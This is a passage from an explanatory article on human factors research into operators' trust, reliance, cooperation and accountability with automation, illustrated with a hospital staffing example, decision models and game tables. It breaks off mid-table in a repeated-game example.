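# Trust, cooperation and accountability between human operators and autonomous systems

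## What trust, reliance, cooperation and accountability mean

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process, usually in work that people did before. Examples include autopilots, hospital ward alarms and programs that draw up staff rosters. A system is autonomous to the degree that it can continue its task without instructions from a person. Few such systems run alone for long. An operator is the person who switches a system on, watches it, shares work with it or overrules it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, ask when operators trust a system, command it or work beside it, and how they behave if they expect to be held accountable for the result.

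Research in this field uses almost entirely everyday words, but researchers give them narrower meanings, which sometimes differ between studies. An example helps to distinguish the terms. Chiou's (2016) industrial engineering dissertation, *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience*, used a computer simulation in which a coordinator assigns staff to patients at one hospital, a scheduling system does the same at a neighbouring hospital, and the two can lend each other staff. Each side started with three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, so the coordinator could fill at most three of six rooms at a time without borrowing staff.

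### Trust and reliance

Suppose the system also forecasts how many patients will arrive at both hospitals and sends an alert when it predicts a shortage of nurses. (Chiou's system did neither.) The coordinator now has to decide whether to believe the forecasts.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. All of these conditions apply to the coordinator, who wants to treat patients, cannot know whether the forecast is right, and will have patients waiting without a nurse if it is wrong. A coordinator who had a complete list of the afternoon's arrivals would not need to trust the forecast. Lee and See note that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had already argued in 1975 that trust might mediate relationships between people and automation as it does between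 people.

Reliance is behaviour. The coordinator relies on the system when they lend out a nurse because it forecasts a quiet afternoon, regardless of their opinion of forecasts.

Lee and See collect definitions that variously treat trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a risky situation a person has already entered. They class trust as an attitude, using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. This distinction is useful in practice because people don't always act on their attitudes. A coordinator may trust the forecast but have no time to open it. Another may doubt it but follow it anyway, with eight people in the waiting room and no better idea. A researcher who measured trust by counting how often each coordinator followed the system would misjudge both.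 Hoff and Bashir (2014) reviewed 127 studies and identified conditions in the working environment that can change how strongly trust and reliance are related.

Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. A veteran coordinator may trust the forecast and still prefer her own. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* cites work on a route-planning aid in which the difference between trust in the aid and self-confidence strongly predicted reliance.

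Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to hold off as long as no alert comes. A coordinator complies by calling in an extra nurse in response to a shortage alert, and relies on the system by taking a blank screen as a reason not to ring the wards.

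Compliance and reliance are worth separating because frequent false alarms give the coordinator grounds to ignore alerts but not to doubt a blank screen, while missed shortages do the reverse. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, describe a hypothesis that compliance depends on trust in signals and reliance on trust in their absence. They also propose that trust makes a difference only where the operator has a clear choice and runs some risk by depending on the system. Meyer and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether compliance and reliance are independent. Outside alarm research, reliance usually has a broader meaning, which is letting the system perform a function or acting on its output.

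### Too much reliance, and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the rejection of a system that could have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the two as over-relying and under-using. Lee and See describe misuse as inadvertently breaking an assumption on which the system depends. If developers built a forecast from data on ordinary weekdays, a coordinator who uses it to staff a public holiday misuses it, perhaps without any way of knowing.

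Calibration is the match between an operator's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the forecast is right nine times in ten on weekdays but five times in ten on holidays, a coordinator who trusts it almost as much on holidays has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. For example, the coordinator may trust the system's forecast of arrivals but doubt its estimate of how long an operation will last.

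Calibration concerns trust over many cases. If a forecast is right nine times in ten, a coordinator who followed it on a day when it was wrong did not necessarily trust it too much. This is easy to forget when people investigate only the failures.

Automation bias is using a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a hospital coordinator who receives no alert does not notice the waiting room filling up on the other side of the glass. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation although better information was available. For example, the coordinator lends two nurses on the system's advice, although the patient list on the desk shows that the hospital needs all three. In both cases, the coordinator could have discovered the problem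 by looking. If no available information would have revealed the shortage, the system failed, but the coordinator made neither error.

### Control, coordination and cooperation

So far the coordinator has used the system's advice, but many operators oversee their system instead, which engineers call supervisory control. The classic definition, which Chiou quotes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), describes a hierarchy in which a computer senses, decides and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates or reprograms it. The coordinator would have supervisory control if she could set the system's targets, watch its roster and cancel any loan she disliked.

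In Chiou's study, the system ran its own hospital with its own staff, and the participant, as coordinator, could only ask it for staff and answer its requests. This is lateral control, in which each party commands its own resources and neither can give the other orders. Other arrangements include manual, advisory, interactive, supervisory and automatic control (Wilkins, 2019, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*). In interactive control, as Chiou describes it, the person and the machine may each propose, check or evaluate solutions.

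The difference affects how widely findings apply. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, observe that research on trust in automation has mostly assumed supervisory control and measured success by how well the operator detects signals. Such experiments can show when people accept a machine's advice, but much less about how they deal with a machine that may refuse their requests.

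Both arrangements require coordination, which Chiou, following an established definition, treats as managing dependencies. Two hospitals that sometimes need the same nurse have to coordinate, and a rule such as "first come, first served" may be enough. Cooperation goes further than coordination because, in Lee and Seppelt's wording, people cooperate when they act in the best interests of the group even against their own.

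Chiou uses two games to explain the contrast. In a pure coordination game, both parties want the same combination of choices and only have to settle on it together. For example, two hospitals must pick the same hour for a handover, and any hour suits both. Cooperation has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that when one hospital lends a nurse for an hour, the lender treats one fewer patient and the borrower, which has a queue, treats two more. Each hospital gets one chance in the day to lend. The table gives the change in patients treated, with the coordinator's hospital first.

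| | System lends | System withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator lends** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Coordinator withholds** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The coordinator's hospital treats one more patient if she withholds than if she lends, whatever the system does, and the same is true for the other side. Yet the two hospitals together treat two more patients if both sides lend than if both withhold. A better timetable cannot solve this problem, because the two sides' goals conflict. Someone has to accept a loss, or the risk of one, to achieve the joint result.

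Some writers on teamwork define cooperation as a desire to coordinate by anticipating one another's needs. Chiou objects that such a desire is hard to distinguish from motivation or from coordination itself, and that the definition ignores cases in which well-meant behaviour does not benefit the whole. Defining cooperation by behaviour also has the advantage that it can apply to a machine, which need not have wishes or feel a sacrifice. Chiou made a scheduling program more or less cooperative by changing how readily it granted requests and whether it checked that the coordinator had a nurse available before asking for one.

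### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's decisions to someone who can reward or punish. Suppose that an hour after lending two nurses, the coordinator has a full waiting room and a manager who wants to know why. Expecting to have to answer the manager can affect the coordinator's decision to lend the nurses in the first place.

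Wilkins, drawing on Bivins (2006), separates accountability from responsibility. A responsibility is an explicit obligation set in advance. Accountability is a readiness to explain actions, judgements or omissions to the people concerned, whether or not such an obligation exists. If the job description requires the coordinator to keep one nurse free for emergencies, she has that responsibility even if nobody ever checks. The manager may also demand that she explain lending a nurse when no rule covered the loan.

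Definitions of accountability vary by field. Wilkins cites one from psychology, in which accountability is pressure to attend to more information and to integrate it in more complicated ways. This describes a possible effect of accountability, and using it as a definition would assume the result that an experiment is supposed to test. Wilkins measured accountability by asking participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions, but people can expect to have to justify a decision without feeling prepared to. For example, a coordinator may know that an interview is coming and feel unprepared for it.

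Legal liability is the separate question of whether the law can make a person or organisation pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It may fall on someone who took no part in the decision, such as the hospital that employs the coordinator or the company that sold the system. A coordinator may have to go through a long and unpleasant interview without being legally liable.

A social sanction is a penalty or reward that other people impose, such as blame, a lost reputation, praise or dismissal. Most of the consequences an operator can expect from other people never involve a court. For example, the ward sisters might stop answering the coordinator's calls after the loan of the two nurses, or thank her if it turns out well. The system can keep a log of its decisions, and Chiou and Lee describe "tracing", which links such decisions to human oversight, as a way to establish who is responsible.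 The coordinator, her manager or the developers must still explain the decisions and face any sanction that follows.

Trust, cooperation and accountability each help people coordinate when nobody can inspect everything the other party does. The coordinator cannot watch every bed in the neighbouring hospital or follow every step of the system's calculations, but trust lets her act on the system's output anyway. Lee and See describe trust as taking the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. Cooperation lets both sides work without a rule for every possible loan. They could not write all those rules anyway because, as Chiou points out, people do not have all the relevant information and cannot foresee what will happen. With accountability, a manager can ask for the reasons behind any decision and so does not have to check every one. Chiou and Lee argue that complete control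 is unattainable in open settings, so some substitute for it will always be necessary.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these matters in several ways, each with a typical weakness. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest steady, but Chiou warns that this precision may produce findings irrelevant to dynamic, complex work. A microworld, a simplified computer simulation of work such as the two-hospital task, is a compromise. Events unfold in real time and depend on earlier choices, while the experimenter keeps control of the conditions. The weakness of a microworld is that no real patients are at risk and each participant takes part for only an hour.

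Observing operators at work is more realistic than simulation, but it makes causes hard to identify because workload, staffing and equipment all vary together. The observer's presence may also disturb the work. Surveys and interviews are a cheap way to collect opinions, but Chiou notes that they draw out reflective answers, which can differ from what the same people do in the moment. This problem is worse with hypothetical cases, in which respondents read a story and assign blame, because the respondents have neither made the decision nor suffered from it.

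Accident reports and court cases describe real decisions and their consequences, often in great detail, but they are a heavily selected sample. If the coordinator follows a poor forecast and no extra patients arrive, nobody writes a report, so these records cannot show how often that kind of reliance ends badly. Investigators and judges also know the outcome before they begin, and a court has to answer a legal question that may have little to do with why the operator trusted the machine.

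## How an operator decides whether to rely: the models

In Lee and See's model, an operator's beliefs about a system affect trust, trust affects the intention to rely on the system, and intention affects reliance. Relying on the system then gives the operator new information about it, which can change those beliefs. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) puts much of this loop into equations. Neither model has a separate term for blame, although an operator who expects to be held responsible for an error has more to consider than whether the system works.

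### Lee and See's loop

Suppose the hospital has a program that can assign every nurse and doctor for the day, and the coordinator can switch it off and assign staff herself. She learns about the program from its screen and from training, colleagues and experience. Lee and See sort this information into three bases of trust.

Performance is what the program does, including its record. The coordinator may know that it left no ward short-staffed last month. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation, such as whether it accounts for nurses' qualifications or only their number. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether she is using it as they intended. If they built it to reduce overtime, she has reason to doubt it on a night when everybody needs to stay late.

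These bases correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, identified as grounds for trusting another person. The match between purpose and benevolence is the weakest, since a program cannot wish anyone well. Lee and See reply that a program's design embodies its designers' intentions.

People also infer one basis from another. A good record suggests a sound method, and a clear purpose suggests what the program will do well. Trust that rests on only one basis can be fragile. If the program has its first bad day on a public holiday, a coordinator who knows only its record cannot tell whether the failure was a fluke, but one who knows that it assumes an ordinary weekday can attribute the failure to the holiday. The bases need not come in a fixed order. Lee and See cite an experiment in which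 operators read a description of an automatic controller's purpose and had a high level of faith in it before they had any record of its performance.

Information about a program can't shape an operator's beliefs if the display leaves it out. If the screen shows only a finished roster, the coordinator learns nothing about how the program made it and may judge the program by how professional it looks. Gossip can also shape beliefs. In one alarm study that Lee and See describe, false alarms slowed people's responses, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted the delay.

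Two coordinators who agree about the program's error rate may still trust it to different degrees. Lee and See argue that people weigh evidence deliberately, but also judge by category ("approved hospital software") and react emotionally when a system confirms or violates their expectations. Lee and See consider the emotional reaction the strongest influence. A person's general disposition to trust, the culture of their country or profession and the structure of their organisation also affect how much they trust a system. Trust based on category works well enough on normal days but can collapse when something abnormal happens, because the assurances behind it no longer apply.

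Factors other than trust also affect whether an operator intends to rely on a system. The coordinator may have so much other work that she would gladly hand over the roster, or she may find that entering the day's absences takes longer than assigning the staff herself. She may think the program is good but that she makes better assignments. She may also judge the risk too high that day, even if her opinion of the program has not changed. Operators sometimes knowingly accept worse results for a while to find out how a system behaves.

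Even a firm intention does not always lead to the intended action. The coordinator may mean to use the program but run out of time to start it, or start it with last week's settings. An organisational rule can also override her intention, for instance if the manager requires the program on weekdays and forbids it at weekends. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

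An operator's reliance on automation also affects how much she later trusts it. A coordinator who never uses the program sees little of what it can do, so she gets little evidence that could reduce her distrust. One who trusts it highly may watch it less, miss its occasional faults and come to trust it more. Lee and See use this feedback to explain why, of two operators who start with slightly different dispositions, one can end up always using the automation and the other never using it.

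### Is trust an attitude or an intention?

Lee and See class trust as an attitude, but Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Many researchers read this willingness as an intention. According to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), researchers studying trust in AI cite these two definitions most often. Studies that claim to measure trust may therefore measure different things.

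Lee and See object that if trust means an intention or a behaviour, researchers will confuse its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and the operator's awareness of the situation. Mayer and colleagues avoid part of this objection because they also separate trust from action. They argue that a person takes a risk only by acting, not by being willing to act. In their model, she acts if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation, and otherwise she does not. The coordinator could be equally willing to depend on the program on two mornings, but use it only on the quiet one because she perceives less risk then.

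To reconcile the definitions, Wisniewski and colleagues propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserving "trust" for the intention. In their model, people weigh perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk and then decide whether to trust. They define perceived risk unusually broadly, so that it covers what the person expects to gain or lose without the system. For example, a driver's confidence in her usual route belongs under risk, while her opinion of the navigation system belongs under trustworthiness.

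This clears up the vocabulary, but it does not quite fit the 1995 paper. For Mayer and colleagues, willingness to be vulnerable exists before the comparison with risk, and the comparison results in action. For Wisniewski and colleagues, the comparison results in trust. Mayer and colleagues also call this willingness an "attitude" in one passage, so the two definitions are less opposed than later citations suggest. Their definition was also meant for a party that the trusting person sees as acting with a will of its own, which is a doubtful description of a roster program.

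Intentions are not easy to measure either. Wisniewski and colleagues warn that researchers can infer an operator's intention from use of a system only if they have controlled for obstacles such as workload and wrong settings.

They also show that an operator can judge a system accurately and still make a poor decision about using it. A driver may judge her navigation system correctly but underestimate her own knowledge of the roads, and so follow it when she should not. Calibrating her trust in the system would not correct this mistake, because she misjudged herself.

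### Gao and Lee's equations

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describes a choice as a preference that builds up while a person's attention moves between possible outcomes. Gao and Lee illustrate it with invented payoffs. If the automation has a fault, relying on it yields −500 and manual control yields +200. If a fault affects manual control instead, relying on the automation yields +500 and manual control yields −200.

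Suppose the operator gives 40% of her attention to a fault in the automation and 60% to a fault in manual control, and takes the payoffs at face value. Automation is then worth 0.4 × (−500) + 0.6 × 500 = 100, and manual control is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × (−200) = −40. The difference of 140 moves her preference towards automation. The difference changes as her attention shifts, and she decides once her accumulated preference passes a threshold.

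The original theory covers a single decision. An operator makes many, and each one affects what she sees next, so Gao and Lee added beliefs that change with experience. Time runs in steps, numbered n. C is the true capability of a form of control and B is the operator's belief about it. When she can observe how that form of control is performing, her belief moves towards the truth:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

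When she cannot observe it, her belief drifts back to B₀, the belief she started with:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × [B₀ − B(n − 1)]

b₁ measures how poorly the display conveys capability. At b₁ = 1, the belief equals the true capability one step earlier. At b₁ = 10, it moves only a tenth of the way toward the true capability at each step. A larger b₀ weakens the pull of the first impression, so the belief returns to it more slowly. Neither b₀ nor b₁ can be less than 1.

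The operator holds one such belief about automatic control, Bₐ, and another about her own manual control, Bₘ. They feed into trust, T, and self-confidence, SC:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × Bₐ(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n − 1) + s × Bₘ(n) + ε(n)

Here s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the current belief, and 1 − s is the weight of the previous level of trust or self-confidence. If s is small, both change slowly. The term ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², which stands for everything else that makes these attitudes fluctuate, and it takes a separate value in each equation. Preference for automation, P, is the difference between them:

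P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

Substituting the two equations into this one gives

P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × [Bₐ(n) − Bₘ(n)] + εₚ(n)

where εₚ is the combined noise, with variance 2σ². The starting preference, z, equals T(0) − SC(0), so a positive z means an initial bias towards automation.

The last element is the threshold, θ. An operator using automation switches to manual control only when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control switches back only when P rises above θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode.

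### Why operators switch late and then completely

An invented example shows how the equations work. The coordinator's manual capability, her belief about it and her self-confidence all stay at 0.6. The program's capability starts at 0.9, as do her belief about it and her trust in the program, so her preference starts at 0.3. The parameters are s = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and θ = 0.25, and there is no noise. At step 0 a fault cuts the program's capability to 0.2, and a technician repairs the fault at step 4. The coordinator can see the program's proposed rosters throughout, even when she does not use them.

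| Step | Belief about program | Trust | Preference | Control during next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.13 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.18 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.27 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | Manual |
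| 8 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.18 | Manual |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.23 | Manual |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Automatic |

The program is worse than the coordinator as soon as the fault occurs, but she keeps using it until step 4, even though she already trusts it less than herself at steps 2 and 3. After the repair she makes the opposite mistake and continues by hand for six steps. Although her trust changes gradually throughout, she switches abruptly to manual work and later back to the program.

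Recovery takes far longer if she can judge the program only while using it. Once she switches it off, her belief drifts towards her first impression and the repair has no effect on it. With a first impression of 0.9 and b₀ = 50, she needs about 130 steps to return to the program. With a first impression of 0.8 she never returns, because her preference cannot rise above 0.2. (Random noise would eventually carry her over the threshold.)

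Gao and Lee draw the same distinction between automation that operators can observe without relying on it and automation they can observe only in use. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar works even when she does not act on its information, but a person learns whether a photocopier sorts pages correctly only by letting it sort some. In their simulations, reliance recovered more slowly after a fault when operators could observe the automation only in use. They suggest this may be why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and incompletely in others. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from simulation, and the data they used to check the model could not test it because every trial began under automatic control, so operators always had a chance to see how well the automation worked.

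The data came from 24 people running a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials, where faults sometimes affected the automatic control and sometimes the manual control. Some participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Participants tended to use automatic control for a whole trial or not at all. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how participants used the automation.

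This fit is less impressive than it looks, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good match to the same data. Their tests of one parameter at a time are more informative. In the condition where the model explained 79% of the variance, removing the threshold reduced this to 6%, because simulated operators then switched back and forth within trials. Raising θ from 0.27 to 0.7 reduced it to 4%, because they hardly ever switched. Setting s to 1, which removes the direct carry-over of trust from one step to the next, had little effect (77%), as did making the display perfectly clear (80%).

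These data therefore support the threshold much more strongly than they support slow-moving trust as the cause of late switching. Evidence that trust itself changes slowly comes from operators' ratings, which the model followed fairly well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. (Anyone who rebuilds the model should read the printed noise value of 0.1 as a standard deviation, because the published thresholds do not follow from a variance of 0.1.)

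### Adding blame

In Lee and See's loop, fear of blame would presumably be part of perceived risk. But people can blame an operator either for following a system or for overruling it, and a single quantity for risk combines the two. The following example, with invented numbers, treats them separately.

The program advises the coordinator to lend two nurses, but she thinks the hospital should keep them. The program is right with probability p, and otherwise she is right. An error causes a loss L, which is the harm to patients as far as she takes it into account. She also receives blame for an error, F if she followed the program and O if she overrode it.

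| | Program right (probability p) | Program wrong (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows** | 0 | L + F |
| **She overrides** | L + O | 0 |

Her expected loss from following is (1 − p)(L + F), and from overriding it is p(L + O). Following is better for her when the first is smaller, which means when

p > (L + F) / (2L + F + O)

Without blame the threshold is 0.5, so she should side with whichever of them is more likely to be right. If L = 10, F = 2 and O = 10, as in a hospital where managers forgive people who followed the program but not people who overruled it, the threshold falls to 12/32 = 0.375. If the managers are suspicious of the program, so that F = 10 and O = 2, the threshold rises to 20/32 = 0.625.

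Between these thresholds, blame makes her choose the option that is worse for patients. With p = 0.4 and the managers who punish overruling, her expected loss is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 if she follows the program and 0.4 × 20 = 8 if she overrides it, so she follows. The expected harm to patients is then 6, when overriding would have made it 4. She may already know that the program is more likely to be wrong, so better calibrated trust would not change her decision.

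The probability p applies only to cases in which the program and the coordinator disagree, and it can be much lower than the program's overall accuracy. If both are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the program has only a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. A manager therefore can't show that the coordinator should have followed the program just by citing its 90% accuracy.

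McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse one half of this problem more generally. Their example is a judge who decides whether to jail or release a defendant after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs c₁, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear costs c₂. Without any extra penalty, the judge should release the defendant if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

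c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

They then add a penalty Δ for releasing a defendant against the algorithm's advice if the outcome is bad. The reasons they give for it include audits and public backlash. When the algorithm recommends jail, the judge now releases the defendant only if the probability is at most

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With all three costs at 10, the limit falls from one half to one third. This is the threshold from the hospital example with F = 0 and equal costs for both kinds of error. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that such penalties make people follow recommendations at least as often as they would without them, and never improve the expected outcome. Outcomes can get worse because the decision no longer uses what the human knows, such as an impression of the defendant in court that would have justified release. In some settings, the result is worse than with no recommendation.

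They propose changing the advice. If judges are too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail, the designer can generally improve decisions by having the algorithm give that recommendation less often, or output "don't know" in borderline cases. Their model leaves out blame for following a wrong recommendation, which can make judges more willing to overrule. Hospitals and courts could also change the penalties, though a designer may find it easier to change the software than a manager's reactions.

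If F and O are equal, the threshold stays at 0.5 however large they are. But equal blame still increases the loss from an error, which can make checking worthwhile. Suppose p = 0.94 and L = 10, and the coordinator can ring the wards to find out for certain who is right, which counts as a loss of 1. Without blame, following the program unchecked has an expected loss of 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so she should not check. If both kinds of error bring blame of 10, the expected loss of not checking rises to 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. Checking is the better choice whenever blame exceeds about 6.7.

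Blame does not necessarily improve decisions. If L covers all the harm to patients, the check in this example costs 1 and prevents an expected harm of 0.6, so it leaves the hospital worse off. Blame helps if the coordinator would otherwise give too little weight to the harm. If the harm to patients from an error is actually 20, a check prevents an expected harm of 1.2, which is more than its cost, and blame of 10 leads her to make it.

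The result also depends on the check being reliable. At the same cost of 1, she gains from it only if it catches more than five in six of the program's errors. If the only available check is a glance at the same screen, blame may make her more anxious without giving her a reason to look. Experiments on accountability can test whether people check more when they expect to answer for their decisions.

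### What the models leave out

The blame calculation covers one decision, while Lee and See's loop and Gao and Lee's equations cover many. Combining them would change some conclusions. A check that isn't worthwhile for today's decision alone may still be worthwhile if it teaches the coordinator when the program tends to fail. Blame that leads her to check could then improve her calibration over time. Blame for overriding could worsen it if it keeps her from ever comparing her own roster with the program's.

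In Gao and Lee's model, the threshold θ can be higher when a decision is important or risky, which makes the operator slower to switch to or from the automation. This might describe someone who fears blame for any switch that goes wrong. But if one switch would bring more blame than the other, the model would need separate thresholds for abandoning the automation and returning to it. The operator also has only two options, so she cannot leave the automation running and inspect its work, which is what much supervisory control consists of.

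The quantities in these models are simpler than what an operator would face. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number for capability may not suit complex systems, and they inferred that number from the timing and size of faults the experimenters had introduced. The coordinator has no such information about faults. She does not know p either, and she may learn F and O only by watching what happens to colleagues who make mistakes. If managers punished one widely discussed override, she may expect more blame than they would impose.

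The models also largely leave out other people. Lee and See pointed out in 2004 that research had not yet examined how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation. Members of such a group need to judge the system, the colleagues who might take over from it, and whether those colleagues trust it appropriately. A night coordinator who leaves the program running for the day shift depends on all three judgements. In the blame model, one person makes the error and suffers the penalty, but members of a group may not know in advance who will have to answer for an error.

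Trust between people also runs in both directions. A colleague may behave reliably because she wants to be trusted. Lee and See cite an experiment in which participants running a simulated plant could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. How participants thought others saw them affected whether they delegated to the supposed person, but not whether they delegated to the machine. This may be because they felt they shared responsibility with a human partner but kept all of it when they used automation.

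In all of these models, the operator decides whether the system runs. The coordinator faces a different problem when a program manages the neighbouring hospital's staff and can refuse to lend her a nurse. She has to predict how it will respond to her requests, and whether refusing one of its requests will make it less likely to help her later.

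## When to control and when to cooperate: the theory

If the coordinator could order the neighbouring hospital's program to lend her a nurse, she would not have to predict its response. But authority over a system is useful only if she can see and understand what it is doing and step in before it does harm. If she can't, or if the nurse works for someone else, she needs the other side to cooperate.

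### What control requires

Supervisory control works when the operator can observe the system, understand its behaviour and override it in time. Somebody must also specify the goal in advance, because otherwise neither the system nor the operator has a criterion for evaluating the results.

Operators can end up knowing less about a process even when a company installs more instruments. Lee and Seppelt describe paper mills where automation moved operators from the plant floor to control rooms. On the floor, many had judged the process by its vibrations, sounds and smells. In the control room they had to relearn the job from displays, which might not show what they needed to diagnose a fault. Better feedback can make up for some of this loss. In one test, pilots detected 83% of mode changes in a cockpit system when they got visual alerts, and all of them when they felt a vibration on the wrist.

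Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car in front, shows why understanding a system matters separately from being able to intervene. Lee and Seppelt describe a version that drops into standby if it would have to brake harder than 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) or if the car becomes too slow. An analyst can list the states the system can be in and the states the driver believes it can be in, then look for events after which the two differ. Here the driver may believe that the system is active when it is on standby. In that case she does not know that she has to brake, even though she can see the road and could brake at any moment.

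She may also have too little time. This cruise control brakes only moderately, so if the car ahead brakes hard, fractions of a second can decide whether she hits it. Antilock brakes adjust pressure within milliseconds, too quickly for a driver to approve each adjustment. Billings, whose work on aviation Lee and Seppelt cite, distinguished management by consent, in which automation acts only if the operator agrees, from management by exception, in which it starts actions on its own. Asking for consent delays every action, while management by exception requires the operator to notice a bad action in time to stop it.

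Goals are easy to specify for cruise control, where the driver sets a speed and a gap, but harder for a flight. Lee and Seppelt mention a flight-planning system that treated weather forecasts as fact and could lead pilots to very poor decisions. Such a system may find the best route for the forecast weather, while the pilots would accept a slower route that leaves them another option if the forecast is wrong.

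All four conditions hold on a well-planned production line. Chiou and Lee accept that a fixed division of labour, in which people and machines each do what they are better at, suited the mass-production factories of the early twentieth century. But the conditions may not last, because an operator who could supervise a system well in its first month may be unable to do so in its third year. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* recounts research in which complacency and automation bias appeared consistently with highly reliable systems, and operators monitored systems less actively as the systems became more reliable.

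### Steering a swarm

Some systems have too many parts for an operator to supervise each one. A swarm, for example, consists of many simple, partly autonomous units, such as several hundred small robots that search a field for land mines. Lee and Seppelt use the term hortatory control for cases like this, where the system keeps much of its autonomy and the operator can influence it only indirectly.

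Suppose one robot is neglecting the north corner. The operator changes settings that affect the whole group instead of sending that robot there. She can adjust how strongly robots follow others that have succeeded, how strongly they follow patterns the group's movement has created, and how much they wander at random. More wandering makes the search more complete, while more following speeds it up and concentrates robots where others have already found mines, which may delay the search of the north corner. The operator needs feedback about the group, such as a map of the area covered, more than she needs the position of each robot.

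Hortatory control is still control, because the robots do not negotiate over the settings, but the operator can no longer decide what any particular robot does. This may be acceptable for surveying a large area and unacceptable when someone has to know that a specific path is safe. Lee and Seppelt add that researchers still have to establish which swarm behaviours people can understand and steer.

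### What favours cooperation

Cooperation becomes necessary when authority is divided. A manager can order her own warehouse to ship a crate but has to persuade an independent supplier. Lee and Seppelt observe that manufacturers increasingly depend on supply chains, which are networks of separate suppliers, transporters and purchasers, instead of turning raw materials into products within a single company. Divided authority is therefore sometimes a choice, and a company that dislikes the results could buy its supplier.

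Private information would remain a problem after a merger. The retailer sees what customers buy, and the factory sees its own backlog. If the retailer orders extra stock as a precaution, the factory may mistake the order for real demand and expand production. In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer demand grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Telling the factory how much to produce does not help if whoever gives the instruction does not know how much is needed. Automated forecasts can dampen the swings, but only if the firms share information and rely on the forecasts.

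Interdependent tasks can go wrong even when everyone controls their own equipment well. With adaptive cruise control, for example, each car responds to the car in front, so small changes in speed can become oscillations along a line of traffic that no single driver can correct.

Conditions that nobody planned for are a weaker argument for cooperation than the others. Suppose a flood closes the road between the two hospitals, and a borrowed nurse cannot get back for the night shift. No rule covers this, so the two sides have to work out who will do without her. A program that only follows instructions is of little use here. But nobody has tested how a program with more discretion behaves in a flood, so the flood is also a reason to let a person take over.

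These conditions show where commands are likely to fail. They do not make anyone cooperate.

### A repeated game

Suppose the coordinator and the neighbouring program each decide every day whether to lend or withhold a nurse. The payoffs below are in arbitrary points, with the coordinator's listed first.

| | Program lends | Program withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator lends** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
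| **Coordinator withholds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

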